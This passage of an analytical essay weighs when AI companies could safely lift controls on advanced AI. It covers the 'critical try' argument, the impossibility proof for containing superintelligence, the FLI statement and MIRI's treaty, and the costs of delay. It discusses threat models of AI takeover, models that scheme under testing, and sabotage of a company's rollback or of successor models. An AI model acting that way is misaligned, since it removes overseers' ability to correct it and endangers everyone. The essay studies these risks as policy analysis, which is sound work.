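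*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* answers with examples of space probes that failed despite this kind of preparation. When NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992, it had experience from earlier probes, had ways to test equipment on Earth and understood the physics very well. NASA lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapours had leaked and built up during eleven months in space, which no test on Earth had reproduced.

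A plan for correcting mistakes can fail as well. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars new software to manage its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no further correction could reach the lander. An AI company that plans to return to an earlier model would have the same problem if sabotage had already damaged its means of doing so.

The examples support a more moderate conclusion than Yudkowsky and Soares draw. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before that update, and careful engineers with a good theory often succeed. *Irretrievability* contrasts NASA's understanding with that of AI companies, whose understanding it compares to medieval alchemy. The dispute therefore seems to be mainly about how much AI researchers understand. A comment on *Irretrievability* quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects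 to learn "a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error" before the critical try.

All those experiments would rely on the same theory of what carries over from Before to After, so an error in the theory would affect all of them. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and a wrong theory makes the model as likely to be unsafe as safe, the risk stays at about 5% however many tests the model passes. To bring the risk down to 1%, developers would have to be 98% sure of their theory. Successful predictions across several generations of models could make them more confident, but all those models would still come from Before.

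Carlsmith also asks whether people could avoid the critical try. He thinks they should try to ensure that no single AI is ever able to take over, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. It would be harder to prevent a group of AIs from being able to take over together, because the defence against one powerful AI will probably consist largely of other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a scheme for AIs to police one another would itself have to work on the first try.

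Controls on automated AI research matter on either view. A company whose models rapidly improve their successors could get far ahead of everyone else, and that is how a single AI might become stronger than all its opponents. The controls also give people more time before the critical try, which they may not recognise when it comes. A company can learn a good deal from testing a model that clearly could not take over, but with each new generation it becomes harder to defend the claim that the model clearly couldn't.

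In a review of the book, Lawfare calls its central thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. That is a fair criticism of anyone certain of disaster. But a company that wants to lift a control needs favourable answers to much the same questions and hasn't settled them either.

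### What computability theory rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that a mathematical proof of safety is impossible, which would rule out proof as an alternative if no single AI can safely pass the critical try by testing. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version of the paper in 2021.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no program can take every possible program and input and always work out correctly whether the program will finish or run for ever. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would be able to do exactly that:

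1. Suppose a checker can always determine, in a finite time, whether program *R* with input *D* will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if *T* finishes.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* finishes. Since no program can do that for every *T* and *I*, the perfect checker cannot exist.

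This proof is correct, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It shows that no single method can give the right answer for every possible program, which leaves open whether a particular program can be checked. For example, anyone can verify that a program that prints the time and then stops is harmless.

The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes fails to reach an answer. A cautious regulator could approve only the programs that the checker proved safe. It would reject some safe programs but never approve a harmful one. Developers could then design systems whose safety was easy to prove.

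Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They think this can't work for superintelligence, partly because its developers would write it in a language that can express any program. But using such a language doesn't by itself prevent verification. Engineers have proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, written mostly in the general-purpose language C.

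Another of the paper's examples, the busy beaver problem, has turned out to illustrate the difference between all programs and some programs. The problem asks which program of a given size writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can solve it. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, people believed that about 40 programs with five internal states would run for ever, but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof, without needing a method that worked for all programs.

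The harder obstacle is that a superintelligent system would take in the state of the whole world. To prove it safe, somebody would have to define harm precisely and describe how the system's actions affect people. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming an explicit operation that harms humans. It is easy to determine whether a language model halts, because it does a fixed amount of calculation for each token and a company can limit the number of tokens. But nobody knows how to state formally, let alone prove, that those tokens will not corrupt a successor.

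Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety, yet are confident, for all practical purposes, that a phone app will not start a nuclear war. They say only that it isn't obvious whether this "practical safety" will extend to superintelligence. A risk limit of 1% a year requires practical safety rather than a formal guarantee, so the theorem doesn't prove that the limit can't be met.

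### Scientific consensus and public consent

Some proposals require more than a convincing technical case. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, released the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The institute had counted more than 15,000 signatures by 22 October.

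The first condition requires a consensus that developers *will* do it safely, not just that they could. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that hurried companies would use it. The statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be or who counts as an expert. A consensus can also be mistaken, though it includes people who have no stake in a company's success.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes signatories who interpret the demand differently. Computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to learn how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or misuse. Taken literally, Bengio's standard would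 exclude almost any capable research model, since someone could misuse its skills.

The second condition is about consent. A catastrophe would kill people who had never agreed to take the risk, and requiring public support gives them a say. It doesn't help establish safety, because even if 90% of the public supported superintelligence, assessors would know no more about whether a model was scheming. In a US poll released with the statement, 64% said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because people in the 95% could be undecided or dislike the present situation for other reasons.

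MIRI's proposed international agreement has more detailed conditions. Scher and colleagues leave the exact terms open, but suggest that governments might lift the restrictions when there is:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been successfully solving relevant problems for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong protection against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI
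- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

Governments might also want to deal first with unemployment or the concentration of power.

Until then, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Companies could still use existing models, but they would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility.

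The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computing power ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, less than one H100 could do what takes 16 today. After five years, a run at the legal limit would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger does today.

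Part of this plan is already out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before anyone trained a model that could substantially automate AI research. They write that once such models exist, governments have to control how people use them as well as how companies train new ones, which requires more invasive inspections. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research, so an agreement signed now would probably need those inspections from the start.

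This plan also conflicts somewhat with the argument about Before and After. Under the agreement, researchers would build their track record on systems too weak to take over. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, even a long record of that kind would leave the critical step untested. They write that they are not hopeful about an international coalition and think humanity should "back off from the problem entirely". Their colleagues' conditions at least describe evidence people could one day collect.

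### What waiting would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about what AI can do, then with every year of delay more people die of diseases that could have been cured, and people who ask for more evidence have to take those deaths into account.

The table gives rough estimates of how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of human extinction to save as many lives, on average, as would be lost by waiting. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. The estimates assume that AI would prevent a certain share of those deaths, and that a delay would postpone this benefit by exactly its own length. They count only people alive today.

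| Share of deaths AI would prevent | One-year delay | Five-year delay | Twenty-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 percentage points | 0.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 0.4 points | 1.8 points | 7.3 points |

If the risk is anywhere near Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, a one-year halt that is used well is easily worth it, even on the optimistic view of AI's benefits. A halt of several decades has to achieve much more, and would be hard to justify if most of the safety gains came in the first few years. A halt would sacrifice less than the table suggests if current AI could deliver many of the benefits. MIRI's agreement would allow both existing models and specialised systems for medicine and science, but Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would forgo useful capabilities, burden industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead.

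A company can do some extra safety work without delaying new capabilities if it takes the computing power from customers. Gan finds that this sacrifices less than taking it from capabilities research if finishing the technology is worth enough to customers. If it is worth less, the company should slow its capabilities research too. So expecting enormous benefits from AI is a reason to resist delay, but not to resist spending far more on safety.

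A more common objection is that rivals would not wait. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting AI progress and later resuming from a worse position would be a "blunder", though he sees more sense in adjusting the pace. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that American controls would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less to steal.

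Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks that a company should stop regardless of what its rivals do. He compares AI companies to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Amodei proposes slowing down, but Häggström argues that a driver who can't see the edge has to stop. This is a good reply to Amodei's confidence that a slower approach will be safe. It is a weaker argument for one company stopping alone, because its rivals would still be putting the same people at risk.

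Whether the leading company would reduce the risk by stopping alone depends on how dangerous its rivals are and how likely its example is to lead to an agreement. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if the company carries on. If it stops, less careful rivals take the lead and the chance rises to 15%, unless the company's example helps bring about an agreement that cuts it to 1%. Stopping is then safer only if the chance of an agreement is above 71%. If the risk from rivals is 8% instead of 15%, the chance of an agreement only has to be above 43%. These figures are invented, and they favour carrying on because they assume that the company's lead would protect everyone from its rivals. If the rivals carried on anyway, the company's own work would add to the risk they pose.

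Finally, some people fear that a halt would never end. Under the agreement proposed in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would review the terms every three years and could amend them, and any country could leave with 12 months' notice. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier proposal on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would let two-thirds of a 15-member council approve exceptions, such as for medical technology.

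The fear still has some basis. Fundamental changes to MIRI's agreement would need consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place even after good evidence emerged. A country that left would have to cooperate while the others made sure it could not pursue superintelligence. But governments and scientists have ended halts before. The moratorium on gene splicing lasted less than a year, and the funding pause on gain-of-function research lasted about three. Scher and colleagues worry more that a halt would end too soon, because a secret project might tempt governments to try to build superintelligence first.

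### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Much of this dispute is about facts. Amodei thinks a year or two of work could greatly reduce the danger, and Lifland thinks that making it very small would take many years. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about stronger systems from experiments on weaker ones, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect those lessons to fail at the critical point. People also disagree about whether auditors could resist commercial pressure, and whether rivals would stop if one company did.

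Evidence could change some of these views. Lifland would have less reason to expect a long wait if researchers repeatedly and correctly predicted how more capable models would behave, and Amodei would have less reason to expect a short one if their predictions kept failing. Both sides have said such facts matter to them. Amodei says he would stop if he thought safe AI was impossible, and Scher and colleagues list conditions for starting again. The critical try is the exception, because nobody can observe its result beforehand.

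People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about what to do. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Amodei accepts that some risk will remain and thinks the benefits, and the danger of leaving AI to authoritarian states, justify continuing.

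Suppose everyone agreed that lifting a control would carry a 2% chance of killing everybody. That is about 164 million expected deaths, as many as AI would prevent in five and a half years if it halved the world's death rate. Someone who compares only expected deaths might lift the control if the alternative was a ten-year delay, but someone who thinks that no company may impose a 2% chance of death on people who haven't agreed to it would refuse. Further tests of the model could change the 2% estimate, but they couldn't establish how much risk is acceptable or who has the right to accept it.
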